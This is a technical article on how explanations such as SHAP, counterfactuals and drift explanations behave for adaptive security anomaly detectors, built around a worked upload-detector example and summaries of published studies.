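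Bilodeau and colleagues found that explanations can also fail on trained neural networks, not just in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether explanations could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the output at the event) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the data came from security, but the tabular data is the closest match to most detectors' features.

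SHAP's calculation remains valid under the theorem, but it is a mistake to use the result to forecast how the detector's score would respond to a changed input. The exception is a linear formula like the original upload detector's, for which the forecast is also correct. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

For larger changes, an analyst can alter the event and run the detector again. One run is enough to learn whether a 300 MB upload would have raised an alert. But Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it could take about 20,000 runs to find out whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, if its output can't change too abruptly.

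Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a theorem that when features overlap, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose bytes sent and packets sent carry nearly the same information, and two equally accurate detectors each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking has to put bytes first for one detector and packets first for the other. It can stay the same for both only if it leaves the pair unranked.

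*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated features can make ordinary attribution fail, even in a very simple function. Its solution is to attribute the score to the group as a whole. The analyst would then learn that traffic volume drove the alert, without the method choosing, perhaps arbitrarily, between bytes and packets.

### Shortcuts that nobody thought to look for

Engineers also use explanations to check whether a model has learned a shortcut. A model for detecting hip fractures, for example, relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such a cue to someone who doesn't know about it. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred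 background in one class of training images. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes switched the model's prediction to the cue's class for more than 85% of them.

When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, attribution methods usually highlighted the tag. They didn't reliably reveal the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in models that didn't use it, so an engineer can't conclude from the highlighting that the model depends on the tag.

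Someone who doesn't know about the cue may inspect only images without it. On such images, three of the four attribution methods gave only weakly similar heat maps for affected and unaffected models, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42, where identical images score 1. But an engineer rarely has an unaffected model for comparison, and the difference wouldn't identify the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier. Participants who saw no explanations gave a model that relied on a planted cue a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who saw attributions gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible cues. The attributions may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received a warning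 and used a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues, and it proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Adebayo and colleagues themselves accept that attributions can confirm a visible cue if the engineer already suspects it.

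They studied only images and say that the findings may not carry over to other data. Features in a security detector have names, so a shortcut such as the address of the machine that generated the test attacks could be easy to spot at the top of a list of important features. A shortcut spread thinly over dozens of traffic statistics would probably be harder to notice, much like the blur. Nadeem and colleagues used explanations to look for features that an example network attack detector should not have relied on, and found that the explanations helped in some cases and were misleading in others. A security team would therefore do better to list the shortcuts it suspects and test each one than to browse explanations for something odd.

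Attackers can make matters worse by manipulating the explanations themselves.

### Feature names that mean little to an analyst

Early versions of a bank's system for finding money mules, people who pass on stolen money through their accounts, gave analysts a chart of attribution values. The analysts found it slow to interpret because they had to know how the engineers had defined each feature. One line in the system's output was "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34", which *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) renders as a sudden spike in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term baseline.

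Sometimes this is a labelling fault that a glossary would fix. Nadeem and colleagues found security studies that replaced feature names with numbers, which made even a readable model opaque. Restoring the names would help there.

A clear feature name isn't enough for an analyst to judge whether a value is suspicious. *eX-NIDS* (2025), a framework for explaining flagged network traffic, gives the example of a high "time to live", a number in each packet that falls by one at every router. A high value may just mean that the packet passed through few routers, so it is a poor reason to call traffic malicious. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) points out that SHAP and LIME describe associations inside a fitted model and don't establish that a feature has the meaning or causal role a reader might give it.

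Some detectors output very little information that could be used in an explanation. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) compares nine earlier detectors that work on graphs of system events. Five flag either a whole graph or separate nodes, with no causal links between the flagged items and no time limits. An analyst who receives a list of processes from such a detector still has to work out what happened and in what order.

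### Alert narratives written by language models

Many developers now have a language model turn the attributions into a prose explanation. The bank's analysts reported that these explanations helped them form a first hypothesis faster. But the language model can misreport the attributions, which can themselves misrepresent the detector, so each step needs its own fidelity check.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a check for the first of these errors:

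1. A language model writes a narrative about the four features with the largest SHAP values.
2. Another language model extracts three things that the narrative states or implies about each feature: its rank, its direction of influence and its value.
3. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches.
4. The first model rewrites the narrative to correct them, and the cycle repeats.

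In one example about a student, the first draft gave a value of 5 instead of 4 for how often the student went out. It also reversed the direction of weekend drinking's influence and swapped the ranks of two features. A reader without the table would have no reason to suspect these errors. Across five datasets, the best combination of language model and procedure cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% after three rounds.

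That is a large improvement, but only in agreement with the SHAP table. He and Martens assume that the SHAP values are faithful to the model. Their check also depends on a language model to extract the claims correctly, and it covers only four features. When importance is spread thinly over many features, as in Ozechi's payment data, a narrative about four of them could be accurate and still leave out most of what drove the score.

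Coverage can be much better when a few features dominate. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical predictions, the features mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. But a narrative can mention a feature and still describe its effect wrongly. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the sign of an attribution that seems counterintuitive, or bring in personal attributes that the underlying model never used. In security, a language model that associates failed log-ins with attacks might report that they raised an account's anomaly score when they actually lowered it.

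*eX-NIDS* separates three kinds of error that can occur in narratives about network traffic. The first is a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct value, as with the time to live. The second is a misunderstanding of what a feature measures, such as giving a throughput in bytes per second when the figure is in bits. The third is an invented value or feature. Comparing the narrative with the SHAP table, as He and Martens do, would catch many invented values but not the mistaken reasoning about time to live.

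Checking the reasoning requires a judge, and researchers increasingly use another language model. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, score explanations from 1 to 5 by how well they matched descriptions of the real attacks. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that such judges agree with people about broad qualities but are weaker at verifying numbers, so a simple program should still check the figures. The attack-investigation study also measured this accuracy on activity that the models had correctly flagged. A false alert has no attack description to compare with, and a narrative could pass the SHAP check while fluently describing an attack that never happened.

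## What an update does to an explanation

In the examples so far, the detector stayed the same while people explained its decisions. Now suppose that the 400 MB upload came from a new backup job, which brings the account's total to 400 MB every day from then on. The detector keeps updating its mean after each day, and each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the mean and 400 MB. After *n* updates, a 400 MB upload scores

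15 × 0.9ⁿ

| Updates, counting the first alert's own | Mean (MB) | Score of a 400 MB upload | Largest upload that raises no alert (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 15.0 | 160 |
| 1 | 130 | 13.5 | 190 |
| 5 | 223 | 8.9 | 283 |
| 10 | 295 | 5.2 | 355 |
| 15 | 338 | 3.1 | 398 |
| 16 | 344 | 2.8 | 404 |

The job raises an alert on each of its first 16 days and none on the 17th. If an analyst opens the first alert on the morning of the 17th day and runs the event through the live detector, it scores 2.8, below the threshold of 3. Any explanation computed from this detector accounts for the 2.8, but the alert came from a score of 15. The explanation could match the live detector exactly and still fail to tell the analyst why the alert fired.

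Adapting was appropriate here because the backup is legitimate, but the numbers would be the same if a thief had been copying 400 MB a day.

### Three causes of a changed explanation

Two explanations of what looks like the same alert can differ because they describe different events, the detector's parameters have changed, or the explanation method used different reference data. The upload detector's SHAP value for volume is the day's upload minus the reference average, multiplied by a weight of 1/20 (one divided by the spread). A different event changes the day's upload, a parameter update changes the weight, and different reference data changes the reference average.

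| What changes | Calculation | Attribution to volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1/20) × (400 − 100) | 15 |
| The event: the upload is 420 MB | (1/20) × (420 − 100) | 16 |
| A parameter: the spread becomes 40 MB | (1/40) × (400 − 100) | 7.5 |
| The reference data: their average becomes 344 MB | (1/20) × (400 − 344) | 2.8 |

The backup job changed the detector's mean, which doesn't appear in this formula. If the analyst recomputes the explanation with the live detector and the original reference data, volume still gets 15. Only the starting score, which is the average score of the reference uploads, changes. It was 0 on the day of the alert and is now (100 − 344) / 20, or about −12.2, so the upload's score is now 15 − 12.2 = 2.8. A dashboard that displayed only the attributions would look the same as when the alert fired. If the analyst also updates the reference data, the starting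 score returns to 0 and volume gets 2.8.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2022) state in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* that any update that changes an event's score must also change the starting score or at least one attribution, because the starting score and the attributions must add up to the event's score.

Retraining can change an explanation even when the data stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports an experiment with 50 models that were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. On a fixed set of test cases, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order in the SHAP rankings, and the least stable pair swapped places about half the time. A SOC that retrains every night could therefore see the top two features of an unchanged event swap places for reasons irrelevant to an investigation.

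*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score for how stable an explanation is across model updates. The score is based on how far the attributions for one fixed event move, on average, from each version of the model to the next, and it is close to 1 if they barely move. Methods that rely on sampling, including some versions of SHAP, may get a low score even when the predictions are stable. A team would first need to repeat the explanation several times on a single version to find out how much of the movement is sampling noise.

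### The same session compared with night workers

Changing the reference data can change an explanation even if the event and the detector stay the same. In the earlier example, a 3 a.m. session with a large upload scored 9, and the Shapley calculation compared it with the sessions of day workers. The explanation could differ if the reference sessions came from night workers, who log in at about 3 a.m. but upload no more than their daytime colleagues.

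| Kept from the real session | Average score with day workers | Average score with night workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither feature | 1 | 2 |
| Volume alone | 4 | 9 |
| Hour alone | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

When the method leaves out the hour, it now fills in the hour from another 3 a.m. login, so the score doesn't change. The score is 2 without the real volume and 9 with it, whichever feature the method adds first. Volume therefore receives 7 and the hour receives 0. With day workers as the reference, volume received 5 and the hour 3.

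The change can also be gradual. If the reference sessions are split evenly between the two groups, the attribution is 6 for volume and 1.5 for the hour. A company that opens a night shift and draws its reference data from recent sessions would see the hour's attribution shrink month by month, even if its detector never updated.

Login hour is a realistic concern. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) applied an isolation forest to patient-data access records across healthcare providers and found higher SHAP values for accesses around midnight and in the early morning. Comparing these accesses only with those of night staff would probably lower the values.

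Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is a fault. *VARSHAP* (2025) calls it an inherent flaw of SHAP and argues that a local explanation should depend on how the model behaves near the event. In its experiment, a change in a distant part of the data turned one feature's attribution for a fixed point from positive to negative. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that people should choose the reference data to fit the comparison they want. In the example, an attribution of 3 for the hour helps explain why the session scored higher than a day worker's, while 0 is correct for a comparison with night workers. An analyst who knows that the employee works nights would want the second comparison.

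But the analyst then has to know which reference data the software used, and a SHAP value by itself gives no hint of that.

 

*RelShap* (2026) reports that the choice of reference data matters little while those data resemble the data the model learned from, but becomes important once the two have drifted apart. With an adaptive detector, this can happen whenever the detector updates and the reference sample doesn't, or the reverse. Even two random samples from the same population can give different results. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew repeated reference samples from a set of hospital records and found that SHAP values and feature rankings fluctuated. Larger samples reduced the fluctuation, and the most and least important features kept their ranks better than those in the middle.

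### How well old explanations fit updated detectors

Ozechi measured how drift and retraining affect explanations of real card payments. He sorted the transactions by time and trained an isolation forest on the earliest 60%, about 354,000. He divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions and trained another forest on each window. He generated the explanations with ExIFFI, which assigns importance to features for the splits that isolate an event.

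The data drifted in every window, with between 54% and 70% of the 376 features differing significantly in distribution from the training period. Two tests found no concept drift. A fraud classifier trained on the early data did no worse on the later windows, and knowing which transactions were fraudulent didn't help another classifier tell early transactions from late ones. The experiment therefore covers only data drift and doesn't show what happens when attackers change their methods.

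In every window, Ozechi tested fidelity by replacing the top five features with their training-period medians. For the original forest, which he never retrained, the average change in score fell from 3.49% in the first window to 3.17% in the fourth, a relative fall of 9.1%. For the forests trained on later windows, the fall was between 3.5% and 10.7%. The original forest's feature rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows. A team that checked only whether the same features kept appearing would have had little reason to suspect the decline in fidelity.

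The original forest's parameters and the replacement medians never changed, so its decline must come from the events. The retrained forests support this. The forest trained on the fourth window had a fidelity of 2.89% there and 3.06% on the first window, which it was never trained on. The later transactions may be harder to explain with five features, however recently the forest was trained. The differences are small, though, and some could be chance, since there is only one forest for each condition and there are no margins of error. Detection declined more than fidelity. The original forest's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are real, fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

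In a separate test, Ozechi checked whether an explanation from the original forest also describes an updated one. He replaced the five features that the original forest's explanation ranked highest and rescored the transaction with the updated forest, then did the same with the updated forest's own top five. Replacing the old top five changed the score by about 3% and replacing the new top five changed it by about 4%, so the old explanations kept 72 to 77% of the effect. Replacing random features changed the score by only 0.2%. The gap between old and new explanations didn't widen over the four windows.

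The study describes the retraining inconsistently. According to its methods section, each updated forest learned only from its own window, but the description of the transfer test refers to forests trained on all the data up to that window. The results suggest that the two tests used different forests, because in the second window the updated forest's own explanations had an effect of 2.9% in the first test and 4.1% in the transfer test. If the transfer test used cumulative data, the original training period supplied 86% of the transactions available to the first updated forest and 60% of those available to the last. Old explanations would probably fit less well on a detector that forgets its early data, as the upload detector does.

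The study is also a single-author preprint that tested only one type of detector. It is good evidence that an update can leave much of an explanation intact, but the 72 to 77% figure may not hold for other detectors.

Ozechi tested whether old explanations describe a new forest. An auditor who has only the live detector needs to know the reverse, whether a new explanation describes an old decision, and the loss in that direction could be larger or smaller than the one he measured. He recommends regenerating explanations after every update when they have to describe how the detector currently works. For an alert that has already fired, the original explanation should be kept, computed at the time from the version that made the decision.

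### Counterfactuals that stop working

After an update, an old feature ranking can remain partly right, but a counterfactual is wrong if its input no longer gets the stated verdict. Suppose the account uploads 500 MB after the 16 updates. The detector raises an alert, and the counterfactual explanation is that 404 MB would have raised none. An administrator therefore caps the backup at 400 MB. The 500 MB upload raises the mean to 360 MB. The backup job then skips a day, so the account uploads its usual 100 MB and the mean drops to 334 MB. The limit is now 394 MB, so the next 400 MB backup raises an alert even though the administrator followed the explanation.

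Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how often this happens to classifiers that keep learning. They trained a logistic regression and an adaptive decision tree on 1,000 artificial samples and generated counterfactuals with RobX, a method designed to withstand model changes. They then fed the classifiers 2,000 more samples while the boundary between the two classes slowly moved. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that still got the desired verdict at the end.

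| Data stream | Classifier | Left unchanged | Repaired along the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating Hyperplane | Logistic regression | 29% | 100% |
| Rotating Hyperplane | Decision tree | 35% | 97–100% |
| Sine | Logistic regression | 75% | 100% |
| Sine | Decision tree | 71% | 95–99% |
| SEA | Logistic regression | 100% | 100% |
| SEA | Decision tree | 99% | 100% |

The losses depended heavily on the kind of drift. The 35% average is also rough, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points over five runs.

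The repair method checks each counterfactual after every ten samples. If the classifier gives the desired class a probability below 0.6, the method moves the counterfactual a small step towards recent examples of that class, with a weaker pull back towards the original event. A variant chooses the direction by fitting a local surrogate, much as LIME does. On the Rotating Hyperplane stream with the decision tree, 200 rounds of repair took about 2.4 seconds, while one round of regenerating the counterfactuals with RobX took 8.4 seconds. But the repaired counterfactuals were about twice as far from the original events as the closest valid counterfactuals, so anyone following them would have to change more than necessary.

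Kostrzewa and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, with simple artificial data and only gradual drift. The repair would also be difficult to use in a SOC because it relies on the true labels of recent examples. A team could count every event without an alert as normal, but then missed attacks would help define normal. The method also retires a counterfactual once the updated classifier gives the original event the desired verdict, as it would for the first 400 MB upload after 16 updates. That makes sense for someone seeking advice, who no longer needs to change anything, but an auditor would still need the original counterfactual.

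Another approach is to build in a safety margin from the start. For the first alert, the closest counterfactual was 160 MB, which fails if the mean drops below 100 MB. A counterfactual of 120 MB holds until the mean drops below 60 MB, but requires a larger change. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets the margin with an ensemble of models, requiring their average probability for the desired outcome to exceed a chosen level. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) provides a formal guarantee for model changes up to a given size.

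Such guarantees cover only the kind of change they assume. In *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026), one method's counterfactuals stayed valid 94 to 100% of the time when the model's parameters moved within set bounds. Across all the kinds of change tested, including retraining, that rate fell to 58.5% on breast-cancer data and 83.5% on diabetes data, but stayed near 95% on two other datasets. Another method's counterfactuals stayed valid on at least 97.9% of retrained and redesigned models, though its certificate covers only small parameter changes. The paper attributes this to the way its models were retrained, so a SOC would have to run the same test on its own update process.

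Robust counterfactuals also have drawbacks. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, study people who receive advice after being refused a loan, and argue that robustness pushes everyone towards the behaviour of the majority. A SOC might see something similar if the explanations for an unusual but legitimate account kept recommending the habits of a typical one. Ganesh and colleagues would give the system's owner some of the responsibility for keeping advice valid, since the owner often has several equally accurate models to choose from at an update and could pick one that does so. Stable advice also carries a risk in security that it doesn't in lending, because an attacker who gets hold of a counterfactual that stays valid through many updates could keep using it to avoid alerts.

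### Tracking attributions in a data stream

Recomputing attributions after every update keeps them current, but it is slow. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) reports that SHAP took over 49 minutes for 1,000 samples with eight features in an online training test, while the training took about 18 minutes.

CDLEEDS, the method that Haug and colleagues developed, decides which attributions need recomputing. If the difference between an event's score and the starting score changes, at least one attribution must have changed, and the software can find this out without computing any attributions. CDLEEDS works in four steps:

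1. It groups similar recent events into clusters.
2. For each event, it records the score minus the starting score. The starting score is the model's output for a moving average of past events.
3. Within each cluster, it compares the older half of these differences with the newer half, using a t-test.
4. If the halves differ significantly, it marks the attributions of events in that cluster as out of date.

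The test depends on the reference average moving with the detector's mean. In the backup example, this movement shrinks the difference from 15 to 2.8. If the reference average were fixed at 100 MB, the difference would stay at 15 however far the detector's mean moved, and the test would find nothing.

Haug and colleagues followed 100 events in each of four datasets and recomputed SHAP values only when CDLEEDS triggered it. This avoided 56% to 96% of the calculations needed to recompute at every step. The resulting attributions differed from the true ones by 0.10 to 0.45 on average. The researchers consider this error negligible compared with attributions as large as 17.5 or −24, but those are extreme values, and the error could matter more for smaller ones. They used logistic regression, for which SHAP takes little compute, and none of the datasets came from security.

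CDLEEDS can also miss a change, because it monitors only the total of the attributions. If an update changed the 3 a.m. session's attributions from 5 for volume and 3 for the hour to 3 for volume and 5 for the hour, the total would still be 8. The analyst would keep seeing volume at the top of the list, even though the hour now had the larger attribution.

Other methods update the importance scores as each event arrives. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) tracks how much worse a model's predictions become when a feature's values are randomly replaced. In one test, the researchers swapped the values of two important features with those of two unimportant ones halfway through a stream, and the scores adjusted.

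The closest method to an incremental SHAP comes from Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*. It uses Shapley values to divide a model's overall improvement in accuracy among the features, and updates each feature's share with the same kind of moving average as the upload detector:

new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × contribution on the latest event

The constant α sets how fast old events lose influence. For reference data, iSAGE keeps a fixed-size sample of past events and replaces a randomly chosen one with each new event, so recent events are more likely to be in the sample.

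Muschalik and colleagues compared iSAGE with recalculating the importance scores over a sliding window. With a frequently changing model and a window of 1,000 events, iSAGE had an average squared error of 0.038. The sliding window used 20 times as many model evaluations but had an error of 0.420, because it gave outdated events the same weight as new ones. In another experiment, they applied iSAGE to an autoencoder that learned continuously from simulated water-pressure sensors. After a sensor failed, its share of the reconstruction error made it easy to identify.

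*Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (2025) applies a related idea to an isolation forest that learns online. For each feature, it plots what the average anomaly score would be if every event had the same value of that feature, using 20 values across the feature's current range. These curves are also updated with a moving average. An engineer could use them to see whether large uploads raise scores less than they did a month ago.

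These importance scores and curves describe the detector's behaviour over many recent events, so they can't replace an explanation of one alert. With α at 0.001, a single theft adds a thousandth of its effect to iSAGE's importance scores, and the next few thousand ordinary events remove nearly all of that contribution.

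## Explaining what changed in the detector

An analyst returning from two weeks' leave may want to know what the detector learned while she was away and whether it still catches what it used to. Reading explanations of individual alerts is a slow way to find out.

A colleague could tell her either how the data changed (the backup account used to upload 100 MB a day and now uploads 400 MB) or how the detector's behaviour changed (it used to raise an alert above 160 MB and now does so above 404 MB). Here the change in the data caused the change in the detector, but either can happen alone. If the team raises the threshold from 3 to 4, the original limit rises from 160 to 180 MB although nobody's uploads have changed. If everyone in the company starts opening twice as many files, the data changes a lot, but a detector that measures only uploads behaves as before.

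### Training a model to tell old data from new

In their survey of drift, Hinder and colleagues use "drift explanation" for methods that describe a change in the data in a form people can understand. People need these methods partly because drift can consist entirely of a changed correlation. For example, uploads may be no larger and logins no later than before, but the large uploads now happen at night.

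Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, explain drift by explaining a classifier. They label each event "old" or "new" by its date, train a classifier to predict the label from the event's features, and then apply any of the existing methods for explaining classifiers. The classifier can do better than chance only by relying on something that changed.

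Suppose a company compares 1,000 sessions from before it introduced nightly backups with 1,000 from afterwards. If 10 of the old sessions and 190 of the new ones uploaded more than 300 MB, a session above 300 MB has a 190/200 = 95% chance of being new, and any other session has an 810/1,800 = 45% chance. Without drift, both figures would be close to 50%.

Bayes' theorem shows that the classifier can capture everything about the drift. For any kind of session A,

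share of A among new sessions = P(A) / P(new) × P(new | A)

For sessions above 300 MB, this gives 0.1 / 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.19, which matches the 190 in 1,000. Of the three probabilities, only P(new | A), which the classifier estimates, depends on how sessions and dates are related.

The best way to explain the classifier depends on what the analyst wants to know. Permutation importance, the measure that iPFI updates with each event, lists the drifting features but doesn't show how they changed. Hinder and colleagues give the example of a zoo webcam, where an explanation that highlights the fox doesn't show whether the fox changed colour or there are no more foxes. A counterfactual is more informative because it shows what an old event would have to look like to pass as a new one. For the backup account, it would turn a 100 MB day into a 400 MB day. An analyst can't read a counterfactual for every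 event, so the method groups the drifting events into clusters and explains a typical member of each.

Labelling events as old or new requires a date for the change, and gradual drift has none. For that case, Hinder and colleagues train a decision tree to predict when each event happened. Each leaf then groups events whose frequency changed in the same way over time.

To test the approach, they added drift to one to five features of several standard datasets and checked whether those features ranked highest. The AUC here is the chance that a drifting feature ranks above a stable one, so guessing scores 0.5. With a small neural network and permutation importance, the AUC was 0.95 when they set one feature to zero and 0.77 when they set five. Shuffling a feature's values was much harder to detect, because it preserves the feature's distribution and changes only its relationship to the other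 features. The network scored 0.59 for one shuffled feature and 0.51 for five, although a random forest reached 0.84 for one. A linear model with permutation importance did no better than guessing for any kind of drift.

The approach therefore seems weakest on changed correlations, which are also the changes people are least likely to notice. A team that picks an unsuitable classifier could conclude that nothing has changed. These tests also measure only whether the right features rank highest, not whether an operator reading the list understands what happened.

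### What makes a single item look new

Drift can also reach a SOC as one strange item. CADE, which Han and colleagues used as a competitor to DeepAID, explains such items for malware classifiers that sort malicious programs into families. He, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, describe how it works:

1. CADE trains an autoencoder on known programs. Besides errors in rebuilding them, the training penalises programs of the same family for being far apart in the compressed form, and programs of different families for being closer than a set margin.
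2. It averages the compressed programs of each family to find the family's centre.
3. It compresses a new program and measures the distance to every centre. If even the nearest is far away, the program counts as drifting.
4. To explain the drift, it takes a typical program from the nearest family and copies some of its feature values into the drifting program. It searches for a small set of features whose replacement brings the program close to the family's centre.

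The penalty in the first step is summed over pairs of programs. With a margin of 10, two programs from the same family that are 4 apart add 4² = 16 to the penalty. Two programs from different families add (10 − 4)² = 36 if they are 4 apart, and nothing if they are 12 apart, which is beyond the margin.

The analyst learns how the program differs from its closest known relatives, which is a sensible starting point for deciding whether it belongs to a new family. An anomaly detector has no malware families to compare with, but a SOC could perhaps use types of account instead, such as those for servers, sales staff and administrators.

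CADE's distances don't reflect what the malware classifier relies on. He et al. tested how well CADE and other drift detectors could identify Android apps that a classifier would misjudge, using 4,410 malicious and 43,641 harmless apps from 2015 to 2020. CADE's AUC was 0.721 on the apps from 2016 but only 0.487 on those from 2020, slightly worse than guessing. Its average over five years was 0.645, about the same as the 0.647 they got by using the classifier's own lack of confidence.

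The comparison is a little unfair to CADE, whose strength is finding new families. But its decline points to a risk for any method of this kind, because the model that explains the drift also learned from old data. He and colleagues suggest that this model may need continual updating too.

### Letting analysts correct the explanation

DREAM, He and colleagues' own system, keeps CADE's autoencoder but connects it to the classifier and to behaviours that analysts have names for. In the compressed form of each sample, some of the numbers each stand for one behaviour, such as stealing information, remote control or stealthy downloads. DREAM learns these from labelled examples, and the remaining numbers capture whatever else separates the families.

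To detect drift, DREAM rebuilds a program from its compressed form and runs the classifier on both the original and the rebuilt version. If the two predictions differ, the compressed form probably lacks information that the classifier uses. DREAM combines this difference with the classifier's uncertainty about the original to get a drift score. To explain the drift, it runs a search like CADE's but replaces behaviours instead of raw features. The analyst might read that remote control sets the program apart, which is easier to check than a list of permissions and function calls.

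The analyst can then correct both the program's family and its behaviours. Ordinary retraining uses only the corrected family label. DREAM uses both corrections to update the classifier and the autoencoder together, so a correction can improve later explanations as well as predictions.

He and colleagues report that DREAM improved drift-detection AUC by an average of 11.5% to 13.6% over three earlier methods, including CADE. They also compared F1 scores after DREAM's updates and after ordinary retraining, varying the number of programs analysts would have to examine.

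| Programs examined | Improvement in F1 over ordinary retraining |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 168.4% |
| 20 | 73.5% |
| 30 | 22.2% |
| 40 | 19.7% |
| 100 | 6.0% |

Ordinary retraining must have scored below 0.4 in at least some of the tests with ten programs, because an F1 score can't exceed 1. DREAM's advantage is largest where retraining barely works. That is still valuable to a team with little time. According to He and colleagues, analysts could examine over 80% fewer programs and still get an updated classifier with an accuracy of 0.9.

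These figures measure the classifier's accuracy, not how well analysts understand the drift. They also measure effort by the number of programs, although correcting a list of behaviours presumably takes longer than choosing a family. Someone also has to supply the initial behaviour labels. For the upload detector, these would be past sessions labelled as backups, file sharing or theft, which few security teams have.

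### Comparing counterfactuals before and after an update

To find out how an update changed the detector, an engineer can run the same events through the old and new versions and list those on which they disagree. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, point out that this list may be short and uninformative after a small update. The two versions can also agree on every test event for different reasons. Artelt and colleagues therefore compare the counterfactuals the two versions give for the same event.

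Suppose a session scores 6 for upload volume and 3 for login hour, on scales where higher means more unusual. The table shows an old detector and two possible updates, all of which flag the session.

| Version | Raises an alert when | Smallest change that avoids the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | volume > 4 | Volume falls by 2 |
| Update A | volume > 5 | Volume falls by 1 |
| Update B | volume + hour > 7 | Volume and hour both fall by 1 |

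The detector gives this session the same verdict every time, but the counterfactuals show what each update did. Under update A, the counterfactual needs a smaller change, still only to volume, so only the limit has moved. Under update B, it also changes the hour. If we draw these changes as arrows on a graph of volume against hour, the arrow for update A points the same way as the original, and the arrow for update B is at 45° to it. Artelt and colleagues measure how much an explanation has changed either by this angle or by the distance between the two counterfactuals. They also rank events by the angle, so that an engineer can start with those whose explanations changed most.

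In one experiment, the researchers trained a decision tree to approve loans, using applicants aged 35 or under, and then retrained it with older applicants included. Comparing the counterfactuals showed that, after the update, some rejected applicants would have been accepted if they had asked for a larger loan. This fault almost disappeared when the researchers retrained the model with extra examples that kept selected explanations unchanged.

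The equivalent in a SOC would be an update after which a larger upload would have avoided an alert. An engineer could spot that from the counterfactuals before an attacker exploited it. The repair is less certain, because the extra examples fix the verdict only at chosen points and the model may still behave oddly elsewhere. Artelt and colleagues judged their method by whether the changes it found matched what they knew about the data. They left testing whether people find the comparisons useful to a future user study.

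### Comparing the rules of two decision trees

A counterfactual explains only one event at a time, but if both versions of a detector are decision trees, software can compare their rules directly. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) converts each path through a tree into a set of inequalities, which a user can combine with those from another tree.

They demonstrated this on a public dataset about incomes. They split the data in half, as if the second half had arrived later, and trained a small tree on each half. Both trees placed a particular person in the lower income group. They then asked what capital gain would move this person to the higher group, with race, sex and type of employer fixed.

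| Tree | Capital gain that changes the verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier | Above 5,095.5 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5 |
| Later | Above 5,119 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,073.5 |
| Both | The same as for the later tree |

A capital gain of 5,100 would therefore have changed the earlier tree's verdict but not the later one's. Making the same comparison for the upload detector, the returning analyst finds that the verdict has changed only for uploads above 160 MB and up to 404 MB.

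Few working detectors are a single small tree. For anything else, REASONX needs a surrogate tree that imitates the detector, and the imitation may be too rough to show a small update. In another demonstration, a surrogate agreed with the original model on 92.1% of held-out cases. If an update changes 1% of a detector's verdicts, most of the differences between two such surrogates, built before and after the update, could be imitation errors. State and colleagues also say user studies are still needed to learn how experts and lay users perceive the tool.

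This comparison and the one by Artelt and colleagues both need the old version of the detector, which a team loses if it overwrites the detector at every update.

### A change notice for the backup account

The upload detector's rule is simple enough that software could write a change notice without any of these methods. The harder decision is when to send one. A notice after every update would mean 10,000 a day at a company with 10,000 accounts. It would be more sensible to send one only when an update reverses the verdict on something that really happened. For the backup account, this is the sixteenth update, after which a 400 MB upload no longer raises an alert. The notice could read:

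> Uploads of 400 MB from this account no longer raise an alert because the limit has risen from 160 MB to 404 MB over the last 16 days. The account uploaded 400 MB on each of those days, which raised its mean from 100 to 344 MB. The threshold (3) and the spread (20 MB) have not changed. All 16 uploads raised alerts, and no analyst has reviewed them. Explaining each alert requires the version of the detector that raised it, not the live one.

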